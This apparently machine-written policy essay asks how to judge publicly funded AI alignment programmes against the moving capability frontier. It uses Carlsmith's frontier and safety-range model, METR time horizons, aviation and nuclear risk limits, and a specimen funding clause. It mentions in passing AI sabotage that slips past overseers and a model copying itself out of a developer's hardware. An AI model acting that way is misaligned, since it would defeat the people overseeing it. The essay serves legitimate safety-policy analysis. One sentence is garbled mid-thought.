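# Success criteria for publicly funded AI alignment work that move with frontier capabilities

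## What it means to judge alignment work against the frontier

The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* defines AI alignment as the effort to steer advanced AI systems to act reliably as intended, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Much of this work is meant for systems that nobody has built yet. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies and tests advanced AI, thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems.

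A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

A government that funds alignment research needs a test of success, at least to decide whether to renew the money, to answer auditors, and to tell researchers what they are supposed to achieve. Some large public projects had an obvious test, such as the Manhattan Project, which had to produce a working atomic bomb. Alignment has no comparable event because the systems that need aligning keep changing. A method that keeps a 2024 model in check might do everything its inventors promised and still be useless on a 2027 model. One response is to judge the work against the most capable systems at the time.

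### The programmes at issue

Public alignment efforts, both proposed and actual, vary greatly in size. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes a very large one. The project would make the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols. It would use their staff to help build secure government data centres faster, with no connection to outside networks, and would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research and train risky models inside those centres. Outside scientists would get access to the internals of large models, and the government would get a platform for training its own. Hammond wanted the state to build systems well beyond what companies could justify commercially, so that researchers could see dangerous behaviour years before such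 systems became cheap. He compared the cost of the original Manhattan Project, $24 billion in today's dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, and thought that several billion dollars would achieve a lot.

Hammond also sorted AI research into three tiers of risk. Under his proposal, companies could extend existing models freely. Anyone developing models "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4" would have to disclose their plans and accept safety tests and outside audits. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government facilities. Hammond expected the boundaries between tiers to shift, for example if more efficient training meant that the same capability required less computing power. These shifting boundaries determine which research to restrict, but the post contains no test for whether the alignment research itself has worked.

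Other American proposals concern building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work, with safety as one component. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model and include safety and security research as one of seven strands in their plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Its first listed priority is to continuously evaluate whether the project is on track on alignment, which presupposes some standard for being on track.

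The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of foreign government bodies, companies and philanthropic funders, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. That total is on the order of a hundredth of what Hammond had in mind. The project is only one part of British spending on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million for the Institute as a whole in October 2026.

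The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* puts two questions to applicants. How can people prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them? And how can people design systems that do not make the attempt? The answers come from many disciplines. Among the examples in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* are:

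- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, which is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, including the question of what a system should remember and what it should forget.
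- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope of making the outcome of training easier to predict.

The funder of these sixty projects needs to know what they achieve together. None of them will "solve alignment" by itself, and it would be silly to ask any one of them to.

### Carlsmith's two lines

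The most useful model for this purpose comes from *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025), an essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic. Carlsmith calls it a toy model.

We can place all AI systems on a single scale of capability, which covers both what a system can do and what its operators give it the means to do. A developer's capability frontier is the level of the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is everything up to the level of the most powerful system it can build and deploy safely. The aim, in Carlsmith's words, is "to keep the capability frontier within the safety range".

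C(t) is the capability frontier at time t, and S(t) is the top of the safety range. The aim is to keep C(t) ≤ S(t) at all times. C(t) can never fall, because it is set by the most powerful system so far. S(t) rises as methods improve, but the best estimate of it can drop suddenly if someone discovers that a trusted method does not work.

Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint determine whether the inequality holds. Safety progress raises S. Risk evaluation, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of where development is heading, shows people where C and S are. Capability restraint, whether by a cautious company or by a government with enforcement powers, holds C back. Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, adds that AI itself increasingly drives both C and S, because AI labour speeds up the next generation of AI and can also speed up safety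 research. People can stay safe by expanding the safety range fast enough that the frontier never overtakes it, by restraining the frontier, or by some mixture of the two. A research programme like the Alignment Project pays for safety progress and some risk evaluation but has no control over C, whereas Hammond's project would have had some.

Carlsmith adds several caveats. Capability has many dimensions, and a model may be excellent at programming and mediocre at something else. He thinks the picture still holds, because the goal is to stay out of the unsafe regions of a many-dimensional space. Building a system and deploying it carry different risks, and a developer who could do something safely may still choose to do it unsafely. People also disagree about where S lies, and someone who believes AI development is safe by default may see no upper limit. Finally, each developer has its own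 frontier and safety range, so one company's caution does not protect anyone from the risks another company takes.

A critic whom Carlsmith addresses as John pressed this last point in the comments under *AI for AI safety*, asking whose line the plan would raise and whose it would hold down, since humanity's survival depends on everybody's. The critic also found the safety range ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it followed the best current understanding perfectly, which the critic said no sizeable company ever will. It could also mean what the company could manage given how its staff actually coordinate, or what it would in practice attempt and get away with. The critic added that C and S are not independent, and doubted that most interventions affect only one of them.

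Carlsmith replied that the earlier essay had already named several of these complications, that he had tried more complicated versions and decided against them, and that he found it natural to think of risk as growing with the frontier and of safety work as having to keep up. These are fair reasons to use the idea as a thinking tool, but weaker reasons to use it as a funding criterion, because somebody will have to decide whether a programme passed.

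Suppose developer A has a frontier of 10 on some scale and can handle systems up to 12, while developer B has a frontier of 8 and can handle systems only up to 5. B is already running systems it cannot handle, but comparing the highest frontier (10) with the highest safety range (12) would miss this. For public safety, the inequality must hold for every developer, and the shortfall to watch is the largest at any developer, even if that developer is not in the lead.

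Still, a research funder does not run B. The sensible reading for a research programme, I would suggest to anyone drafting one, is too personal a matter to leave implicit: 

two drafters will choose differently, so the criterion has to state which S it means. Judging researchers by what their methods allow in competent hands is fairer to them. Judging by what companies do in practice is closer to what the public cares about. In what follows, C(t) is the frontier across all developers and S(t) is the highest level that anyone can handle safely with the methods now available, and the case of developer B stands as a warning about what that leaves out.

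### Three ways to state the shortfall

When C exceeds S, there are at least three ways to measure the gap. The difference is C − S. The ratio is S/C, which equals 1 when the safety range just reaches the frontier and falls towards 0 as the range drops further behind. The lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the current level of S. If the lag is six months, a developer who used only models at or below the frontier of six months ago would be inside the safety range.

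An example shows how these differ. Suppose the yardstick for the frontier is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The frontier is 8 hours and has been doubling every six months, and safety methods suffice for models with time horizons up to 4 hours (the safety range). The table shows this starting point and three hypothetical versions of the following year. In each version, the safety range ends the year at half the frontier.

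| Situation | C (hours) | S (hours) | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| A year on, frontier still doubling every 6 months | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| A year on, frontier doubling every 3 months | 128 | 64 | 64 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| A year on, frontier and safety range both at a standstill | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 18 months |

A rule that the shortfall must shrink each year gives contradictory results here. When the frontier speeds up, the difference grows sixteenfold while the lag halves, so the same year fails if the shortfall is measured as a difference and passes if it is measured as a lag. When everything stops, the lag triples although nothing has got worse.

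The measures also require different kinds of scale. A difference means little unless the steps on the scale are about equal. A ratio needs a true zero, which hours have and many composite test scores lack. The lag needs only a reliable ordering of models by capability and a dated record of the frontier. It is also easy to explain to a minister. The AI Security Institute already reports another gap this way. It found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity performance of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. However, that gap compares one model's capabilities with another's, and locating S is much harder than testing a second model.

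### Absolute, frontier-relative and hybrid criteria

An absolute criterion sets a required level in advance that does not depend on how capable AI becomes. One example is "By 2030, the programme must produce a monitoring method that catches 99% of sabotage attempts by a named 2026 model." OpenAI's former superalignment team aimed to "build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted by Carlsmith). That goal is roughly of this type, because human level does not change when a new model comes out.

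With a frontier-relative criterion, the required level rises or falls with the capability frontier. For example, a criterion could state that "at each annual review, the lag between the safety range and the frontier must be shorter than at the last." The same requirement could apply to the oversight gap, the difference between what frontier models can do and what their overseers can reliably check. A programme meets such a criterion by catching up, and can do so for years while the frontier remains above the safety range.

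A hybrid criterion applies the same fixed limit on risk to each new frontier model. An example is "For each new frontier model, the probability of a catastrophic loss of control must be below one in 10,000 per year." The usual way to show that a model meets the limit would be a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

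The hybrid form can be expressed in Carlsmith's model if risk rises with capability. Safety is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith notes that the model works with any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. Let r(c, t) be the risk from a system of capability c under the methods available at time t, and let p be the highest risk the public will accept. Then S(t) is the largest c for which r(c, t) ≤ p, and requiring r(C(t), t) ≤ p is the same as requiring C(t) ≤ S(t). The limit p stays fixed, but staying within it takes more work as models become more capable. The choice of p also determines S(t), so two officials with different tolerances for risk can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether there is a shortfall.

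### What public programmes have adopted

No enacted public programme appears to have formally adopted a success criterion that moves with frontier capabilities. This conclusion is based only on the published terms of the Alignment Project and the announcement of one larger grant, so there may be counterexamples in the European Union, in the United States or at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

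People around the Alignment Project describe alignment progress relative to the pace of AI development. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, said at the launch that alignment progress was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. Mia Glaese of OpenAI said in the UK government press release that "alignment has to keep pace". The objectives in the UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, include closing the gap between present methods and future systems, but they give no measure of the gap and no date for closing it.

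The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets familiar terms for grantees. Assessors judge a proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. The Institute pays researchers monthly in arrears if they submit reports on their milestones, then checks a final report to see whether they have met "all agreed outcomes". A project could fully pass that check in a year when the frontier moved further from the safety range. This seems right for a single grant, since a mathematician at Yale or Stanford cannot be held responsible for an AI company's release schedule. The gap in the design is that no published test applies to the portfolio as a whole.

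The larger grant went to LawZero, to which Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026. LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. The press release announcing the grant includes no test of success, but the funding agreement may.

A frontier-relative or hybrid criterion therefore has to be assembled from proposals and company practice. Companies already run safety tests on new models before release, which sets a precedent for repeating the assessment with each model. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a stricter version, in which a company may not proceed until a neutral third party has certified that its safety case meets clear standards. He adds that this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

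## Choosing between a fixed target and a moving one

Anyone drafting a success criterion first has to decide whether the required level should move. A fixed level gives researchers a stable aim and lets an auditor compare one year with the next, while a moving level keeps the test tied to the systems in use. Several common arguments on each side are weaker than they look.

### The case for letting the target move

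"Solve alignment" is the obvious fixed target, but nobody can define it precisely enough to audit. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents (far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task), can safely get the main benefits out of them, and have not lost control of AI along the way. He sets aside several stricter standards, which would require methods that extend to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build, safety measures that let a careful developer keep up with a reckless one, or a guarantee against ever losing control. His own definition does not guarantee even a few safe decades, because one company could meet it when a rogue AI from elsewhere was already loose. A minister could therefore keep a promise to solve alignment and still fail to prevent a disaster.

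*Alignment is infinite*, a philosophical essay, argues that no finite method could handle alignment once and for all, just as no finite protocol could do all of mathematics. That may well be right, and it rules out "solve alignment" as a contract term. But funders can still set a fixed target well short of a full solution, such as catching 99% of sabotage attempts by a named model. They already pay mathematicians to prove particular theorems, even though mathematics has no final method either.

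Those targets become outdated, which is a different problem. Suppose a government writes a test in 2026 and applies it in 2030. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every six months, as in the earlier example, it will have doubled eight times by then, and the models in the test will manage tasks only 1/256 as long as frontier models can. The programme could pass the test even if nobody still uses those models.

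A drafter can avoid this by fixing the level far above today's frontier. OpenAI did so in 2023, choosing superintelligence over AGI as its target partly because it did not know how fast the technology would develop. Such a target stays relevant for longer, but nobody can run the full test until a system of that level exists, so flaws in the methods may be discovered late.

The best argument for a moving target is that the risk comes from the systems people build and use. The public gains very little if alignment research succeeds on every model except those that pose the risk. These include models that a developer uses only internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that thieves could steal such a model, and that a powerful enough model could copy itself out of the company's hardware before its training was complete. A moving target should therefore follow the most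 capable model in existence, whether or not anyone can buy it.

### Objections to a moving target

A programme with a moving target never finishes. Aviation safety work never finishes either, and nobody objects to that, but the comparison suits a regulator with a permanent staff better than a research programme, which has to tell a treasury when it will no longer need funding.

A better reply is to include a stopping condition. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations* essay defines an "endgame" as a point at which AI poses only a "negligible" existential risk, either permanently or for "long enough" to let people plan the future carefully. An auditor couldn't check "negligible" or "long enough", but a drafter could make the idea checkable, for example by winding the programme down after five consecutive years in which every new frontier model stayed within the safety range.

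A programme with a moving target can also succeed because the frontier has stalled. If chip supplies dried up and AI companies stopped making progress, even weak research would slowly close the gap. The public would be safer in that case, but if the criterion also decides which researchers keep their funding, a team that achieved almost nothing would get credit for a chip shortage. Requiring the safety range itself to rise partly fixes this. If the gap is measured as a lag in months, the same shortage would instead count against the team, because the lag grows during a standstill.

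Safety work can also keep pace with capabilities and still leave an intolerable risk. Suppose that overseers miss one sabotage attempt in a hundred in every generation of models, but each generation can do more damage with the attempts that get through. Expected harm then keeps growing even though the miss rate never worsens. A constant gap is better than a widening one, as defenders sometimes reply, but it can still be too large. Only a limit on the risk itself addresses this problem.

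The last objection to a target that follows the frontier is that it takes continued scaling for granted. The target itself does not, because restraint also counts towards success. But people read public documents as signs of what a government expects, and those expectations can affect whether its rivals rush. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each estimates the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects its rival to hold back can have good reason to do the same, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The two countries' expectations of each other can therefore sustain either rushing or restraint.

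A research programme that plans only for a racing frontier slightly reinforces the wrong expectation that the frontier will keep racing. The drafter can correct this by listing a slowdown among the possible responses to a bad review. *Safety Features* similarly recommends that the leaders of a government AGI project keep the option to slow down if the evidence turns against speed.

### A fixed target in practice: Superalignment

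OpenAI made the best-known attempt at a fixed target. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, that would solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the four years. The team would build the automated alignment researcher mentioned earlier, search it for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

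According to a footnote, solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This criterion for success was absolute and had a deadline, but it had no identifiable judge, because that community has no membership list and no procedure for declaring itself convinced.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders had left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had about 25 members at the time. Half a dozen sources told him that it never got close to its 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. One source said nobody had settled whether the 20% meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end. The team did publish some research, including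 December 2023 experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

This history is weak evidence about whether a four-year target was achievable, because the team never had the promised resources to try. It is better evidence for interim checks. The only deadline was in mid-2027, so outsiders had no agreed point in the first year at which to ask where the computing power was. A yearly review would have provided one, whether the target was fixed or moving.

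After Leike resigned, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety work must "match the stakes of each new model". That is close to a moving target, though they gave no measure or date. Kahn noted that their approach put much more weight on testing models under development than on theory for later, more powerful ones. A drawback of moving targets is that a team required to show results on the next model has less reason to work on a problem that will matter five models from now.

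### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have lived with fixed risk limits for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, expects any failure condition that would normally destroy an aircraft to have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one in ten million for all system failures together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

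(1 in 1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The figure has not changed since, but the FAA does not rely on it alone. Designers must also ensure that no single failure leads to catastrophe, and a good calculation is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. For some evacuation equipment, too many factors affect the probability for anyone to calculate it, so the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

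Nuclear regulators took longer to set numerical safety goals. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for quantifying the safety of light-water reactors until 1975. The commission tried out a set of goals from 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their cancer risk from all other causes. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once per million years of reactor operation. In 1990 it called a core damage probability below one in 10,000 per reactor-year a useful benchmark.

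The staff tried for years to define a "large release" and failed, and the commission let them stop in 1993. Anyone who writes "catastrophic loss of control" into a clause will likely have similar trouble defining it. The commission also treats its safety goals as "goals" and not limits, and it refused to turn its numerical objectives into licensing standards because the estimates were too uncertain.

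British nuclear regulation treats a risk of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk of one in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Two thresholds might also suit AI, since they leave room for judgement in the range between them, where the estimates are least reliable.

A regulator would need an accident record to set a limit for AI the way the British authority set one for Concorde. No such record exists for catastrophic loss of control, and compiling one would require such catastrophes to happen. The regulator would also need a reasonably complete list of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify and bound their failure modes, whereas frontier AI systems have general-purpose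 capabilities and work in open-ended environments. AI systems can also fail in ways that hide the error.

An aircraft designer can multiply the probabilities of two failures after checking that they have no common cause. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so using a second copy to check the first may add much less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities would imply. The unit of risk also matters, because a risk of one in a million per hour for each copy comes to about one expected failure every hour when a million copies run at once.

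Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks people might accept an extinction risk from AI of one in 100 million, while some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, so it hardly matters whether the acceptable limit is one in 100 million or one in a million. The important question is whether one in ten is anywhere near right, and nobody has the evidence to settle it.

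Developers have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 8% for defining its risk tolerance, and advised it to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. For now, a drafter could publish a number as a goal, as in the nuclear example, and add design rules that do not depend on that number, as in the aviation example. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that sorts AI risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each estimate, which shows the uncertainty more clearly than a point estimate with nine decimal places.

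### Testing the hybrid criterion on a stall and a jump

The aviation rule is already a hybrid criterion in the sense used here, because the limit stays at one in a billion and each new type of aircraft has to meet it. A similar rule for AI would not go stale, because it would apply to each new model. It would also prevent work from counting as successful while the risk was intolerable, provided that someone can estimate the risk. That makes it the natural compromise, but it needs to work when frontier capabilities develop in unusual ways.

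Both cases begin at the earlier starting point, with a frontier (C) of 8 hours and a safety range (S) of 4 hours. In the first, the frontier stops advancing for two years and researchers raise S to 6 hours. In the second, the frontier advances three generations (doublings) in one year and researchers raise S to 16 hours. The absolute criterion in the table requires S to reach 12 hours by the end of the period.

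| Criterion | Two-year stall: C stays at 8, S goes from 4 to 6 | One-year jump: C goes from 8 to 64, S from 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: S reaches 12 | Fail | Pass |
| Relative: difference shrinks | Pass (4 to 2) | Fail (4 to 48) |
| Relative: ratio rises | Pass (0.5 to 0.75) | Fail (0.5 to 0.25) |
| Relative: lag shrinks | Fail (6 to about 26 months) | Fail (6 to 8 months) |
| Hybrid: S reaches C | Fail | Fail |

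In this example with invented numbers, research went slowly during the stall and very well during the jump, and only the absolute criterion reflects that. The difference and the ratio score the stall higher than the jump. The hybrid criterion correctly shows that the frontier model lies outside the safety range in both cases.

Under the hybrid criterion, a programme that starts far behind will fail every year, however much it improves. This is a good reason to use the hybrid criterion to define what the public needs from the programme as a whole, and fixed milestones to define what individual research teams have to deliver.

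If S had already reached C before a stall began, the clause has another gap, because without a new model nothing triggers a new assessment. During the stall, people can still run more copies of the old model, connect it to new tools, or discover that a trusted safety method does not work. The clause should therefore require a fresh assessment every year as well as for every new model.

If capabilities jump, assessors may instead face three assessments in one year, or a single assessment of a model that has skipped two generations, with no experience of anything in between. Such a jump would violate the assumption in Google DeepMind's safety approach that progress will be roughly continuous. Filan (2025) discusses this assumption with one of the approach's co-authors in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

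*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends several triggers for reporting: a regular interval, a set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of any capability on an agreed list. When the paper came out in September 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold. An eightfold increase in a year would have triggered three rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and one under each of the others. A public programme needs to choose its own trigger, or developers will decide how often it checks.

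### A specimen clause in three versions

The clause below has six blanks, in italics. All three versions share the same opening and ending.

The success criterion can be absolute, relative or hybrid. Each version specifies the models covered, a yardstick for their capability, a judge of their safety, and the consequence if the programme does not meet the requirement. A system counts as safe if the judge finds that its yearly probability of causing a catastrophic loss of control is below a stated tolerance. The absolute version requires that, by a set date, the available methods can make any system up to a level of 100 on the yardstick safe. The relative version requires the gap between the most capable model covered and the most capable system that the available methods can make safe to be smaller at each scheduled review than at the last. The hybrid version requires that the available methods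 can make each new frontier model safe before a developer first uses it, and again on a set date every year.

The level of 100 is only a placeholder. The table gives possible entries for the blanks and the mistakes to avoid.

| Blank | Possible entry | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every frontier model, including those in internal use only | Covering only models on public sale |
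| Yardstick | Time horizon on a named set of tasks | Leaving the choice until the results are in |
| Tolerance | One in 10,000 as a limit and one in 1,000,000 as a goal | Giving a number without defining the catastrophe |
| Judge | A named panel with no stake in the result | Appealing to a "community" that cannot give a verdict |
| Date | The same day each year, or one final date with yearly checks | Setting one distant deadline and nothing before it |
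| Consequence | A published explanation, a revised research plan and advice to ministers on slowing the frontier | Cutting the budget automatically |

Deciding what happens after a failed test needs the most care. In the jump year above, researchers quadrupled the reach of their methods and still failed the relative and hybrid tests. An automatic funding cut would hurt a successful programme just when the public needed it most. If a programme fails because the frontier advanced too quickly, the response has to reach the people who control the frontier, whom a research funder can usually only advise.

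## Choosing how to measure the frontier

The specimen clause left blank which models it covers and how to measure their capabilities. A drafter has to fill in both before anyone can say where the frontier is. The models come first, because testers can only measure models they can access.

### Whose frontier counts

The risk argument above supports tracking the most capable model in existence, released or not. Figures from late 2026 show how much this choice changes the target. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability measure, which combines many tests. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, while a model it was using internally in November scored 186.3. Anthropic's best internal model gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point gap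 between the two models represents about two months of progress at that pace. A programme that reported a three-month lag behind the released frontier would therefore be about five months behind the best internal model.

Counting internal models also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated pace of AI progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

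Internal models are hard to measure because outsiders need the developer to give them access. METR, the Berkeley non-profit that devised the time horizon, spent months investigating how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, but the public version of its report leaves out some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access similar to an employee's. A clause that covers internal models should make this kind of access a condition and state what the judge will assume if a developer refuses. One crude rule would be to assume that the developer's best internal model is a fixed number of months ahead of its best release. The number would often be wrong, but any developer with a smaller gap between the two would have a reason to prove it.

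The next choice is between one country's frontier and the world's. A national frontier makes little sense for most governments. If Canada judged its alignment spending against the best Canadian model, the target would be easy to reach and would have little to do with the American models that Canadians use every day. The American frontier is currently also the world's, since general benchmarks consistently put Chinese models months behind, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. But if China took the lead, a criterion tied to American models would leave out the most dangerous system in the world. "The world's" is the safer wording, although nobody outside China can test a Chinese company's internal models without the company's help.

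Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would set a lower target. In the AI Security Institute's comparison of cybersecurity skills, mentioned earlier, two of them were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. If the same delay applied to the time horizon, and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a closed frontier of 27 hours would mean an open one of 7 to 12.5 hours. But the safety range would also be lower, because a method that relies on the developer watching what its model does stops working once a stranger runs the model on a private machine. A drafter who wants to cover both should set a separate test for each, because a single lag would mix two frontiers that have different safety methods.

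### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, built the first version of the time horizon at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks take a person between one and 30 seconds. The hardest collection consists of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The researchers then ran each AI model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

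P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a skilled human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half.

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, starts with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This does not mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours, and it may take far less time to do the task.

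METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The frontier time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which much valuable work lacks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them, so human performance is less useful as a standard of comparison. The estimates are also very uncertain near the top of the scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress,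 so an auditor couldn't use it to check a three-month lag. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimates for individual models, because estimates based on the same tasks share many of the same errors.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative, and that the tasks are unlike real work because a computer scores them, they involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges the differences from real work. These differences are a good reason to distrust any claim that a 27-hour model can replace an employee for three days. They matter less for ranking models, which is all that measuring a lag requires, unless developers have trained some models much more heavily than others on this kind of work.

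In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. The objection has force because a stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. If b is 1 in the formula above, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of two hours or less. A 50% success rate is a low bar for an employer, but a model that succeeds in half its attempts at sabotage is already a serious problem, so 50% suits a safety criterion quite well.

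With METR's figures, a drafter can work out what a constant lag would mean. Suppose the safety range stays three months behind the frontier. If d is the doubling time in months, then

S = C × 2^(−lag/d)

and a 27-hour frontier has about 15 hours covered.

| | Frontier (C) | Covered (S) | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours | 0.56 | 3 months |
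| A year later | 272 hours | 153 hours | 119 hours | 0.56 | 3 months |

Researchers have had to extend their methods tenfold in a year just to keep the lag and the ratio constant. The difference has also grown tenfold in that time, from a day and a half of skilled work to about three weeks. Whether this difference is tolerable depends on what a model could do with the uncovered part, which no time horizon can show. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same three-month lag would leave only about 8.5 of the first 27 hours covered. A clause that sets a maximum lag should therefore also specify what happens when the doubling time changes.

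### Composite indices

A time horizon is based mostly on software tasks. Composite indices try to cover a wider range of tasks by combining many tests into a single score. The simplest method is a weighted average, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses for its Intelligence Index. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the firm has to choose the weights, and when it changes the list of tests it has to issue a new version whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

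The research group Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, describes how it places models and tests on the same scale. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on test k is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C_m − D_k)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_k is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every test. If model A took only an old test and model B only a new one, a third model that took both can link them.

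If a model gets nearly everything right on every test, the index can't show how far above the hardest test it is, so the index needs a steady supply of hard tests. Its units are also partly a product of the formula. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Lewis also worries that the choice of tests depends on what current models can do, so two measures might show the same acceleration because they share this flaw.

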